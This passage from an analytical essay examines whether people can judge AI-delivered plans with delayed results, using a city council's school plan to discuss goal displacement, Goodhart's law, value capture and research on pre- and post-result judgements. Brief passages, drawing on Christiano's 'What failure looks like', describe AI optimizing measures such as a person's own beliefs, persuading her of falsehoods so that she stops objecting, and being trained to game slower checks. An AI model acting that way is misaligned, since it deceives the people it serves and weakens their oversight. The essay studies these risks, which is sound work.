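The Tennessee researchers had a proper comparison from the beginning and got a result quickly, but that first result was misleading. An official who looked after one year would have had good evidence for expanding the programme, and would probably have felt no need to look again. The sixth-grade results may not be final either. Researchers who used admission lotteries to study Boston's public preschools found little effect on test scores but a clear increase in college attendance. So an early result can make a programme look better or worse than it later turns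 out to be, and a council with only the early result can't tell which.

### How soon the results of AI work appear

The work people give AI systems in 2026 ranges from tasks with instant results to tasks whose results stay hidden. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are at the instant end, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, accepts or rejects them almost immediately. People still have to make sure the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but they can do that by reading it.

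Automated software tests run in minutes, and users find many of the remaining faults within days. It may take months to learn whether other engineers can maintain the code, or whether it has a security hole that no test covered. These results come late, but someone usually discovers them.

A single experiment may take only weeks, but a laboratory may need years to learn whether it chose a fruitful research direction. An idea can also look better on paper than it does after someone has carried it out. Company strategy adds the problem of comparison, because nobody can see how the same company would have done with a different strategy. If profits rise after a firm enters a new market, they might have risen anyway. Public policy often has all four problems, as the school plan does.

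Most of the evidence that governments already use AI for this last kind of work involves advice and drafting. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often asked AI for a second opinion. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations, which staff would then work on. Albania's government has gone further, at least in its announcements. In September 2025 it named an AI system called Diella a "minister" and said the system would gradually take over decisions about public tenders. But awarding contracts is closer to administration than to setting a country's direction, and in the other two examples a person still makes the decision. Companies seldom disclose how they wrote their strategies, so it is harder to say how much of that work AI does.

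An AI that only drafts plans can still end up making some of the decisions. An official who receives one draft regulation a month can ask what it leaves out, but with fifty a month she may do little more than look for errors. If the AI's draft timetable for the schools drops the orchestras, a busy council may never discuss them. Still, as long as people make the final decision and have time to think, they can refuse a plan or demand a trial first. In strategy and policy, the premise that principals hand over work with late or hidden results is, for now, more a forecast than a description of common practice.

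### Most AI work gives quick results

One could object that this forecast rests on an unusual kind of work and treats it as typical. Companies mostly pay for things like code, customer service and translation, where they soon find out if the work is bad. The objection is probably right about the number of tasks, and it should reassure anyone who thinks that using AI at all means losing touch with results.

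However, the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much they matter. A city may ask an AI ten thousand questions about bus timetables and only one about how to organise its schools for ten years, and that one answer could matter more than all the others. The third premise requires only that some work of this kind has large, lasting effects.

Quick results may also measure something other than what matters most. A hospital can see on the first day whether an AI's new appointment system runs, and within a month whether waiting times have fallen. If the system shortened appointments, the hospital may need years to learn whether doctors missed more cancers as a result, and a patient whose cancer was missed may never connect the mistake with the system.

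People are also likely to consider an AI's success at fast work when deciding whether to give it slow work. A council that has watched an AI run its bus timetables well for two years has good reason to let it continue. If the councillors then ask it to redesign the schools because of that record, they are in much the same position as Hogarth's personnel manager, who had only ever seen the people he hired.

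## Checking that the AI delivered versus learning that the goal was wrong

Suppose the AI is as reliable with schools as it was with buses. The council asks for higher test scores and gets them within a few years. The councillors now know that the AI does what they tell it, but higher test scores may still have been the wrong goal.

A delivery check means finding out whether the AI achieved the goal the principal gave it. Goal discovery means finding out whether that goal was right. Roughly, a goal is right if the principal would still choose it after living with the results.

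### Verification and validation

Engineers similarly distinguish verification, which is checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it does the job its users need done. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as two questions, which appear in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

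In its systems engineering handbook, NASA asks engineers to verify a product against every "shall" statement in its requirements. They then validate it under realistic conditions, if possible with the people who will use it. For example, a pilot might sit in a mock cockpit in dim light and try to read the controls. Some products pass verification but fail validation, which can lead to an expensive redesign or even end the project.

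Validation comes closer to goal discovery than verification does, but it mainly tests a product against what its users already expect. NASA's engineers, for example, validate a product against expectations that its users agreed on and wrote down beforehand. If the council validated its school plan this way, teachers might try the new timetable for a week and find that lunch is too short, but they would be unlikely to find out whether the city should have been aiming at test scores. Validation can still lead users to change their minds, because NASA wants its engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product.

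### Four combinations

The AI may or may not deliver, and the goal may be right or wrong:

| | The goal was right | The goal was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI delivered | Scores rise, and the councillors are glad of the schools they now have | Scores rise, the orchestras close, and the councillors wish they had asked for something else |
| The AI did not deliver | Scores stay flat, and the city misses out on schools it would have been glad of | Scores stay flat, and the city is spared schools it would have regretted |

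To find out whether the AI delivered, the council needs the test scores, preferably along with those of similar schools that did not follow the plan. More test data would not help it find out whether the goal was right. For that, it needs to know what people think of high-scoring schools once they have them. The councillors could visit classrooms, talk to parents and, much later, ask former pupils.

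If scores stay flat, the council has no high-scoring schools to visit, so it can't easily find out whether it would have liked them. It will probably buy different textbooks and try again. If the goal was wrong, a more capable AI makes things worse by achieving it.

Delivery can be hard to check too. Few people would object to the Cambridge-Somerville programme's goal of keeping boys out of trouble, but most of the men who had taken part as boys were wrong about whether it had worked.

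### Why proof of delivery says little about the goal

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. The odds that the goal is right, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the goal were right than if it were wrong.

Suppose the council starts out 70 per cent confident that higher scores are the right goal, which is odds of 7 to 3.

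| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that scores met the target | 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| An experienced result four times likelier if the goal is right | 4 | 28 to 3 | about 90% |
| An experienced result four times likelier if the goal is wrong | ¼ | 7 to 12 | about 37% |

A competent AI is equally likely to raise scores whether or not the city will be glad of them, so the report should leave the council's confidence at 70 per cent, even if an auditor confirms every figure in it. The other two rows might describe councillors who spend a week in the schools and either like what they find or are troubled by it.

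The ratio of 1 is an assumption. Councils that choose goals carelessly may tend to choose easy ones. If the AI meets 80 per cent of wrong goals and 60 per cent of right ones, a report of success should lower the council's confidence that its goal was right to about 64 per cent. Alternatively, a badly chosen goal might provoke teachers into resisting the plan, in which case success should slightly raise the council's confidence in the goal.

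The ratio of 4 may also be too high, because councillors might be pleased with the results even if the goal was wrong. Councillors who have paid for a plan tend to like it, and through goal displacement they may have come to want the scores for their own sake. If they have an 80 per cent chance of enjoying their week in the schools when the goal is right and a 60 per cent chance when it is wrong, enjoying it should raise their confidence in the goal only to about 76 per cent.

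### The fusion generator

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines getting a design for a home fusion generator from a future language model and sharing the plans online. The generator works as advertised, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. The design can also easily be turned into a bomb, which the AI would have told him if he had thought to ask. Once the plans are in wide use, people eventually work this out for themselves, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage.

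The generator passes every check of whether it does what its owner asked for. Testing it for longer wouldn't have helped, because a generator that heats a house without trouble gives its owner no reason to think about bombs. Wentworth argues that people don't generally learn which questions to ask through trial and error.

However, the builder learns nothing new about what he wants. He already didn't want his neighbours to have nuclear weapons, and one sentence of warning would have stopped him from publishing the plans. The case shows that perfect delivery can end in disaster, but it is weaker evidence that people must live through the results to correct their goals.

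In another case from Wentworth's essay, a warning would not be enough. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. An AI could tell him that the powder will explode, but he doesn't know enough to check this by reasoning. Testing it would mean mixing explosives in his own yard on the instructions of an AI he may have no reason to trust. The lord knows what he wants, unlike a councillor torn between music and scores, and lacks only a source he can trust about the facts.

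### Mathematics in 2026

Proof checkers give mathematicians some of the best ways in any field to check that an AI delivered what they asked for. AI systems can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, objected to the way AI companies were using such problems as a benchmark. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), states that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

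The medallists explained that famous problems used to be landmarks, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas along the way. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors gave students problems largely to develop their skills. Mathematicians seldom had to choose between the answer and the understanding, because the two usually came together. An AI can now supply an answer before anyone understands it, and the medallists fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground".

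People also noticed the problem in this case, and they acted before a generation of students had grown up without the skills they were worried about. That counts against the more pessimistic versions of the argument. Mathematicians had already called for action on AI in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The medallists' declaration gained more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

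The mathematicians noticed the problem under unusually favourable conditions, though. The AI results were public and arrived quickly, and experts were examining them. Many of these experts had also long known what they valued. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand mathematics, which a count of theorems doesn't measure. The declaration therefore looks more like the defence of an old goal than the discovery of a new one. Noticing what was wrong also didn't put the mathematicians in charge, since AI companies were choosing many of the mathematical problems.

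Some mathematicians disagree with the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that people's ideas of mathematical understanding and of valid proof have changed many times. He expects AI to change them again, and he doesn't mind if it takes a whole community to interpret what an AI produces. If he is right, the mathematicians of 2050 may be glad of a kind of understanding that today's medallists would hardly recognise. Checking more proofs won't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what AI-written mathematics does for people over several decades.

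### Standards that people form while grading

The medallists could at least say what they wanted, which people often can't do even for small tasks. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers set up automatic tests for an AI that picked out the names of companies and other things from 100 tweets. The developers marked the AI's answers good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen chose tests that agreed with their marks.

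The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift. Some developers wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two developers first required every item on the AI's list to be a proper noun, but after reading more answers they decided it was enough if most items were. Another noticed that some answers kept the hashtag in front of a company's name while others dropped it, and had to work out whether this mattered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said.

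Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because the developers were adapting them to whatever the AI produced, and a different AI would produce something else. The study was small, the sessions lasted about an hour, and nobody used the tests in a real product. The study also doesn't show whether the new criteria were better. The developers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too fussy, or they may have settled for what the AI could do.

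This is mildly encouraging for the council, because the developers learned something about their standards within minutes by reading the AI's work. Councillors who read ten very different school plans might discover preferences they didn't know they had, perhaps faster if an AI evaluator suggested criteria they had missed. But the developers were only learning what a good list of names looks like, and they could not learn from grading the lists whether the lists were worth making.

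### Experiences people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, thinking beforehand can't supply the missing standard. Her main example, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), is whether to have a first child. People usually try to imagine being a parent and compare that with staying childless. Paul likens them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it, so she can't know how much she will enjoy it. In Paul's view, prospective parents can't put a value on parenthood for the same reason, so they can't rationally choose by weighing what it would be like.

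Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. She thinks having a child is usually both.

Other philosophers think people can know more than this in advance. Someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood involves. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that similarities between new and familiar experiences often give people enough partial knowledge to estimate how much they would like the new one. The paper also imagines a mystery box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Transformative Experience*. Everyone who looks into the box enjoys it, but nobody can describe what they saw. It still seems rational to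 look. Paul replies that people who rely on other people's reports in this way are no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like for them.

Her reply is somewhat convincing for a prospective parent but much less so for a council. Councillors are choosing for other people's children, so they have good reason to rely on reports from cities that have already lengthened the school day. Paul's argument should worry them more if they rely instead on imagining how they will feel.

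Personal transformation also complicates the Bayes example. If living with a result changes people's preferences to suit it, they will be glad of it whether or not their original goal was right. Parents who grew up in a city with no school orchestras may not miss them, but it would be odd to conclude that closing the orchestras was a good idea. Some philosophers propose giving weight to the preferences people have at every stage of their lives, including the ones they have lost. The earlier music lovers' preferences would then count, but someone would still have to decide how much.

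### Helping someone who is still learning what she wants

An AI that treats people's requests as final can stop them from finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a mathematical model. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and the player has to divide her turns between trying machines and playing the best one so far. In the paper's version, the player asks for a machine, and a robot decides which one to play. She sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests. The payout stands for how much she likes the result, so she learns her own preferences as she plays.

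The researchers simulated players who followed five different learning rules, with four machines and 50 rounds. Under four of the rules, the player did worse than she would have alone if the robot assumed she already knew what she liked and occasionally made mistakes. One player usually chose the machine with the best record and sometimes tried one at random. A robot with a correct model of her learning raised her score by 2.13 points on average, while a robot that assumed she already knew what she liked lowered it by 3.95.

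Suppose one machine pays out half the time and another 80 per cent of the time, but the player was unlucky on her only try of the better one. She mostly asks for the worse machine, so the robot treats it as her favourite. When she asks to try the better one again, the robot treats this as a mistake and overrules her. She loses an average of 0.3 points a round and never finds out. Chan and colleagues proved that a player who always picks the machine with the best record can get stuck like this permanently if the robot plays whatever she has asked for most often. Someone who checked only whether the robot gave her what she usually asked for would find nothing wrong.

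A robot that allowed for her learning took a more useful approach in a version where it could either choose a machine itself or let her choose. It first tried all the machines, so that she could see what they paid before it relied on her choices. Then it let her choose for a while, and finally it played the machine she seemed to prefer.

There is also a limit on what the robot can learn by watching her. To pick the best of *N* machines with an error probability of at most *f*, it needs her choices to carry at least (1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1 bits of information about which machine is best. With 1,024 machines and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 bits. Her choices can't carry more information about the best machine than she has learned from the payouts, so if all the payouts arrived after the last round, the robot could learn nothing from her choices about which machine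 is best.

The players were simulated, with simple rules and immediate payouts, so the model is a poor guide to how often real people would get stuck. The limit also applies only to what the robot learns from the player's choices. A real AI can draw on what millions of other people have written about their regrets, and may guess correctly that she would like a machine she has hardly tried.

### Turning goal errors into delivery errors

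If the council had written "raise test scores and keep the orchestras open", closing the orchestras would clearly have been a failure to deliver. It seems that with enough conditions, the council could make every mistake about its goal count as a failure by the AI, and there would be no distinction between a wrong goal and a failure to deliver. *How to specify an alignment target* suggests that people may not need to write the conditions down, because when they ask an AI to do something, they usually mean that it should do it in the context of their broader values. An AI that understood the councillors well might have protected the orchestras without being told.

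The line does move in this way. In the fusion generator example, a single condition about weapons would have made the disaster a delivery error. But somebody still has to check whether the longer instruction is right. In a presentation to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) applied validation to the requirements as well as the finished product, asking whether the requirements "properly represent the customer need". The councillors can list only the conditions they have thought of, and they still can't say how much music they would trade for higher scores.

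The councillors could avoid this by asking for "schools we will be glad of". That goal could hardly be wrong, but nobody could check whether the AI had achieved it until the councillors knew whether they were glad of the schools. They would still have to wait for the same evidence to find that out.

A fuller instruction still helps. Suppose half of the council's 30 per cent doubt about its goal comes from side effects it can foresee. The council can raise its starting confidence from 70 to 85 per cent by adding conditions that rule these out. If the AI then reports that it has met every condition, but would have been equally likely to report this if the goal were wrong, the council's confidence should stay at 85 per cent.

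## How a measurable proxy becomes the goal

The councillors can learn from that evidence only if they still care about more than high scores when it arrives. The council chose test scores as a proxy for a good education, but after several years of tracking them, it may have forgotten that the scores were only a proxy.

Suppose the city's schools raise their scores by drilling pupils on old exam papers, and the pupils read no better. This is an example of Goodhart's law: once people make a measure their target, it often stops being a good guide to whatever they wanted it for. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. A councillor who wants children to read will be annoyed to hear about the drilling and may ask for a better test.

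Goal displacement happens when a principal comes to want the proxy itself. A councillor who now wants higher scores for their own sake sees no problem when she hears about the drilling, because the scores went up and she no longer has the standard by which she could have objected.

One way to tell these failures apart is to show someone a case where the measure improved while the thing it stood for got worse, and see whether they mind. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, George Dantzig rejected the computer's menus because he still wanted a dinner he could eat. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a software executive pays for fewer error messages. He too would presumably mind if a customer told him how often the program failed, but his successor, who has only ever seen the dashboard, might not.

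### From means to end

The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in 1940, in an essay on bureaucracy and personality. A bureaucracy needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes the ones who do. Merton argued that officials gradually come to see following the rules as the job itself rather than as a way of serving the public. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed.

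Merton was writing about rules, but much the same can happen with numbers. For the council, it might take four steps:

1. The outcome it cares about, how the pupils fare as adults, is out of sight.
2. It hears about the proxy often. The city publishes scores every year, and schools hold practice tests every few weeks.
3. Praise and money follow the proxy. A head teacher whose scores rise gets a friendly newspaper article and a new science block.
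4. People restate the original aim in the proxy's terms. The city's annual report starts calling a school "good" when its scores are above average, and anyone defending the orchestras has to argue that music helps with mathematics.

Scores can come to matter more than music without anyone deciding that they should. The council needs a way to share out money, and scores are a fairly sensible one. But councillors who join in the sixth year learn what a good school is from the annual report, and they may never hear that their predecessors meant anything else by it.

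### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar process that can affect individuals as well as institutions. People whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming, encounter a simpler version of them, usually a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen tells of a couple who wore step counters on a long European holiday and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. He suspects they favored walking because no device gave them a score for art or friendship, not because they had decided walking was more important.

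The councillors are good candidates for value capture because many of them began with only a feeling that the schools should be better. People in this position have no clear goal for a number to replace, so they can adopt the number instead of working out what they want.

Nguyen accepts some uses of a proxy. Someone can follow a step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels healthier and give it up if she doesn't. She is still judging the number by what she wanted from it. He also grants that ready-made values are motivating and easy to explain to other people, but they may fit a particular person or place badly.

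Capture can be hard to detect by asking people what they value. An academic may still sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding while judging each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this application capture. A similarly captured councillor might be dismayed to hear about the exam drilling but still vote for the budget that rewards it. Her vote would be better evidence of what she is pursuing than her dismay.

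Two of Nguyen's cases come from other researchers' fieldwork. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools after the magazine *US News* began to rank them. Before the rankings, the schools pursued different missions, such as serving a local community, and applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted. Once the rankings began, a school that stuck to an unusual mission usually ranked lower and lost donations and applicants, so administrators could change course without changing their values. Nguyen thinks many applicants were captured, because they took it for granted that they should go to the "best" school and looked up which one that was. He grants that others were only thinking about what employers would say.

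The other case is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee that produced it also published a long report warning that the index was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. If Merry is right, a measure can become the goal even when no money is at stake, and a clear warning may do little to prevent it.

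Nguyen worries most that capture stops people from learning through experience. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them absorbed or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to climb routes of increasing difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself once he looked for interesting routes that he could climb gracefully. A fully captured climber would probably have taken the same misery as a reason to train harder. Similarly, a captured council could visit its schools, see the unhappy nine-year-olds, and ask only whether unhappiness was lowering their scores.

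### Experiments with managers

Accounting researchers have studied a related habit called surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure of their strategy were the strategy itself. A firm that wants loyal customers might send out a satisfaction survey, and its managers might then focus on improving the survey results. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Managers were most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less prone when it depended on several. The researchers had predicted this from a psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead.

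Pay makes such results harder to interpret, because a manager whose bonus depends on a survey has a good reason to pursue a high score whatever she believes about customers. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers lose sight of the aim behind it, even when their pay didn't depend on it. The study also supported the idea that people treat a measure as the goal partly because doing so takes less mental effort.

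People who are not managing anything also seem to be drawn to numbers. In 2024, Linda Chang and her colleagues reported experiments in which people chose between options that each had a different advantage. When one quality was given as a number and the other in words, people tended to choose the option with the better number. The researchers attributed this largely to numbers being easier to compare. If the council's papers give reading scores to one decimal place and describe the orchestras in a paragraph, the orchestras may be at a disadvantage even if nobody argues against them.

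Helping to choose a strategy appears to protect people from confusing it with its measures. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers who had helped select a strategy were less likely to make this mistake, perhaps because they remembered what the measures were for.

These experiments are better evidence for the early steps of displacement than for the last one. They show people treating a measure as the aim during a short task, and many of those people might have corrected themselves if reminded of the aim. Finding out whether people come to want the measure for its own sake after several years takes fieldwork like that on the law schools, where many other things were changing at the same time.

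### When the measure is the principal's own opinion

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano lists pairs of goals that sound alike, one easy to measure and the other hard:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping her find out what is true |
| Making her feel less uncertain | Giving her more knowledge |
| Raising the life satisfaction she reports | Helping her to live well |
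| Reducing the crimes people report | Preventing crimes |
| Increasing her wealth on paper | Increasing her real control over resources |

He offers these as examples of Goodhart's law, in which two goals diverge when people optimize hard for the easy one. But the principal could notice the divergence more easily in some pairs than in others. A mayor who doubts the figures for reported crime can ask a sample of residents whether they have been burgled. An investor who doubts her paper wealth can try to sell some of her assets.

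In the first three rows, the measure is the principal's own belief or feeling, which she would also use to decide whether to complain. Someone persuaded of a falsehood does not feel misled, so an AI that optimized for such a measure could remove her objections directly, without the years of reports and rewards that the council went through. Christiano also imagines police forces that reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security, which would make crime much more like the first three rows.

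People sometimes correct a mistaken belief. A voter who believes a false promise may find out within a year. But with a ten-year plan, the council might have to rely on the mistaken belief for most of the decade.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

People may still need proxies. The council has to decide something, and it can't measure a good education directly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off, starting from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

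In the model, how good things are depends on several features of the world, and the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, getting more of one feature means accepting less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing the proxy completely drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. As long as a left-out feature is above its minimum, reducing it slightly frees resources to increase a feature the proxy counts, which raises the score.

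Neth gives an example with two features, which could stand for the city's test scores (*x*) and its school music (*y*), in invented units. The true value of the schools is *x* + *y*. The budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be no more than 20, so each further unit of either feature costs twice as much as the one before. The proxy is *x* alone, and the city starts with 3 units of each:

| Scores (*x*) | Music (*y*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
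|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the city has money to spare, so it can raise scores without cutting music, and the schools get better. After that, it raises scores by cutting music. Raising scores by the final quarter of a unit means losing two units of music.

However, maximizing the proxy isn't always harmful. If a city started with only 2 units of each, the value of its schools would rise slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for harm, but Neth argues that it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall low enough, and that it rules out cases in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. His simpler condition is that some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and that losing it completely would make things worse than they are now,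 whatever else improved. A city with decent orchestras and happy pupils probably meets this condition, but one whose schools are failing in every respect may not, and it could reasonably push hard to raise test scores for a while.

A proxy can also be worth using when working out the real goal would take too many resources. The best the city could do within its budget is about 6.64, with equal amounts of scores and music, which is 2.39 more than it gets by maximizing scores. If working out what it really wants would use up the equivalent of 3 units, the council would do better to maximize scores.

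Neth thinks the most plausible remedy is to pursue a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. The council would only need to tell whether the true value of its schools is going up or down, not measure it. In the table, the council would stop soon after the second row. Neth acknowledges that the direction can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed or have other causes. His results also describe what happens eventually, not how soon it happens.

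This remedy can limit the damage from Goodhart's law only if somebody still cares about the third column. Goal displacement makes the remedy fail, because a council that has come to want scores for their own sake looks only at the first column, where the numbers never fall.

### How strongly people are drawn to measurable goals

Ngo doubts that institutions are under much pressure to pursue measurable goals. Economists have plenty of advice on how to raise gross domestic product, one of the most closely watched numbers in politics, but politicians ignore most of it. He would be pleased if they tried harder to raise it. He also thinks that firms which pursue crude measures often lose to firms that don't. A company that maximizes its revenue growth, for example, is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain.

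Christiano replied that he expected AI to make measurable goals easier to achieve than other goals, not to make competition fiercer. He thought organizations pursuing measurable goals would therefore succeed more often and control a growing share of resources. He added that some measurable goals, such as making money or surviving, are also long-term. Ngo later wrote that he had misread the argument as one about competitive pressure and no longer fully endorsed his criticism.

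Ngo's observation about politicians still seems right, and is a good reason not to treat displacement as inevitable. But if Christiano is right about which organizations grow, a society could come to pursue measurable goals without anyone changing their mind. Suppose schools that concentrate on scores expand and the others close. After twenty years, the city's schools would focus mostly on scores, even if no head teacher's goals had changed.

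They also disagreed about whether people could keep some measures free from this pressure. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use to train an AI from the slower, more laborious checks made once it is in use. An AI that had never trained on the slower checks would not have learned to game them. Christiano expected developers to train their systems to do well on those checks too, and thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to do so. The council might conclude that a measure is likely to stay informative for longer if it affects nobody's budget and the AI never trains on it.

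YouTube shows that people can revise a measure even when a lot of money depends on it. Its recommendation system originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012, the company shifted its emphasis to how long people watched, and later added surveys asking viewers what they thought of the videos. Its managers evidently still wanted something that clicks did not measure.

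Quick feedback helped YouTube's staff, since a viewer who feels cheated by a title leaves within seconds. The new measure, viewing time, also became a target. YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in 2016. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the staff still thought of those hours as a proxy.

### What AI adds

A measure seems most likely to replace people's goal when they start with only a vague idea of what they want, can't see the real outcome and rely on that measure alone. This is even more likely if their pay or reputation depends on the measure, or if someone else chose the strategy. The Fields medallists had valued mathematical understanding for decades before AI companies began to collect solved problems, whereas a council that has never decided what it wants from its schools has a much vaguer goal, which a measure could more easily replace.

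AI could make several of these conditions worse. Annual tests give the council ten reports in ten years. An AI that estimated every pupil's reading level weekly, for 40 school weeks a year, would give it 400 in that time, but still none on the pupils' adult lives. If the AI also devises the strategy, the councillors lose the protection that managers seem to get from helping to choose one. An AI told to raise scores will probably describe its progress by scores, which makes it easier for the council to do the same. A more capable AI can also move the city down the table faster, perhaps reaching the last row before anyone notices that the second was better. Neth likewise expects proxies to fail more often and more harmfully with AI, because developers optimize AI systems so intensively and deploy them so widely.

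These are mostly inferences from experiments on people using ordinary performance measures, and AI could also have the opposite effect. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when managers' pay depended on several measures, and AI makes it easier to add measures. It could summarize thousands of letters from parents or track how many pupils still play an instrument. A council that saw all this each month would have less reason to treat any one number as the goal. But Neth points out that even a large set of proxies can leave out something nobody knows how to measure, and the councillors would still have to notice for themselves if the children had stopped enjoying school.

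## How judgements made before the results compare with judgements made after

Even a council that still cares whether children enjoy school has to decide on the AI's plan before any child has followed it. Researchers have measured how wrong such early judgements can be by studying work whose results arrive within days or months. In the most direct comparison, experts rated research ideas at the proposal stage, and other experts rated the same ideas after someone had carried them out.

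### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Researchers at Stanford asked experts to rate ideas for new ways of prompting language models, without telling them which ideas came from human researchers and which came from an AI. The experts thought the AI's ideas were more novel and more promising. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas were good in practice.

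Forty-three researchers each named the topics they knew and received a random idea from those topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got one from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. A new group of 58 experts then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

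| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

People who read the proposals rated the AI's ideas 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored 0.66 points lower than the human ideas. Ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures.

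It is safer to conclude that the AI's apparent advantage disappeared than that the human ideas were actually better. If each idea counts once, none of the differences between the two groups after the experiments is statistically significant. Several become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

The first raters were almost exactly right about the average effectiveness of the human ideas, but they were much worse at judging particular ideas. Ratings of an idea before and after the results were mostly weakly correlated. For excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

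The raters' comments suggest why. People reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. People reading a finished project could see whether the method had beaten a simple alternative. They also noticed problems that the proposal readers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Some of the AI's proposals were also too ambitious. One included an evaluation by native speakers of several languages, which a rater thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that no person had checked the results. In all, researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ideas, but excluding those six did not change the main findings.

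The AI's ideas all concerned prompting and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what current models would produce in other fields. Some newer evidence suggests that people should not judge ideas by the text alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired ideas that researchers had carried out with rewrites that nobody had tested. A judge reading only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, though some of the untested rewrites may really have been better.

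### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

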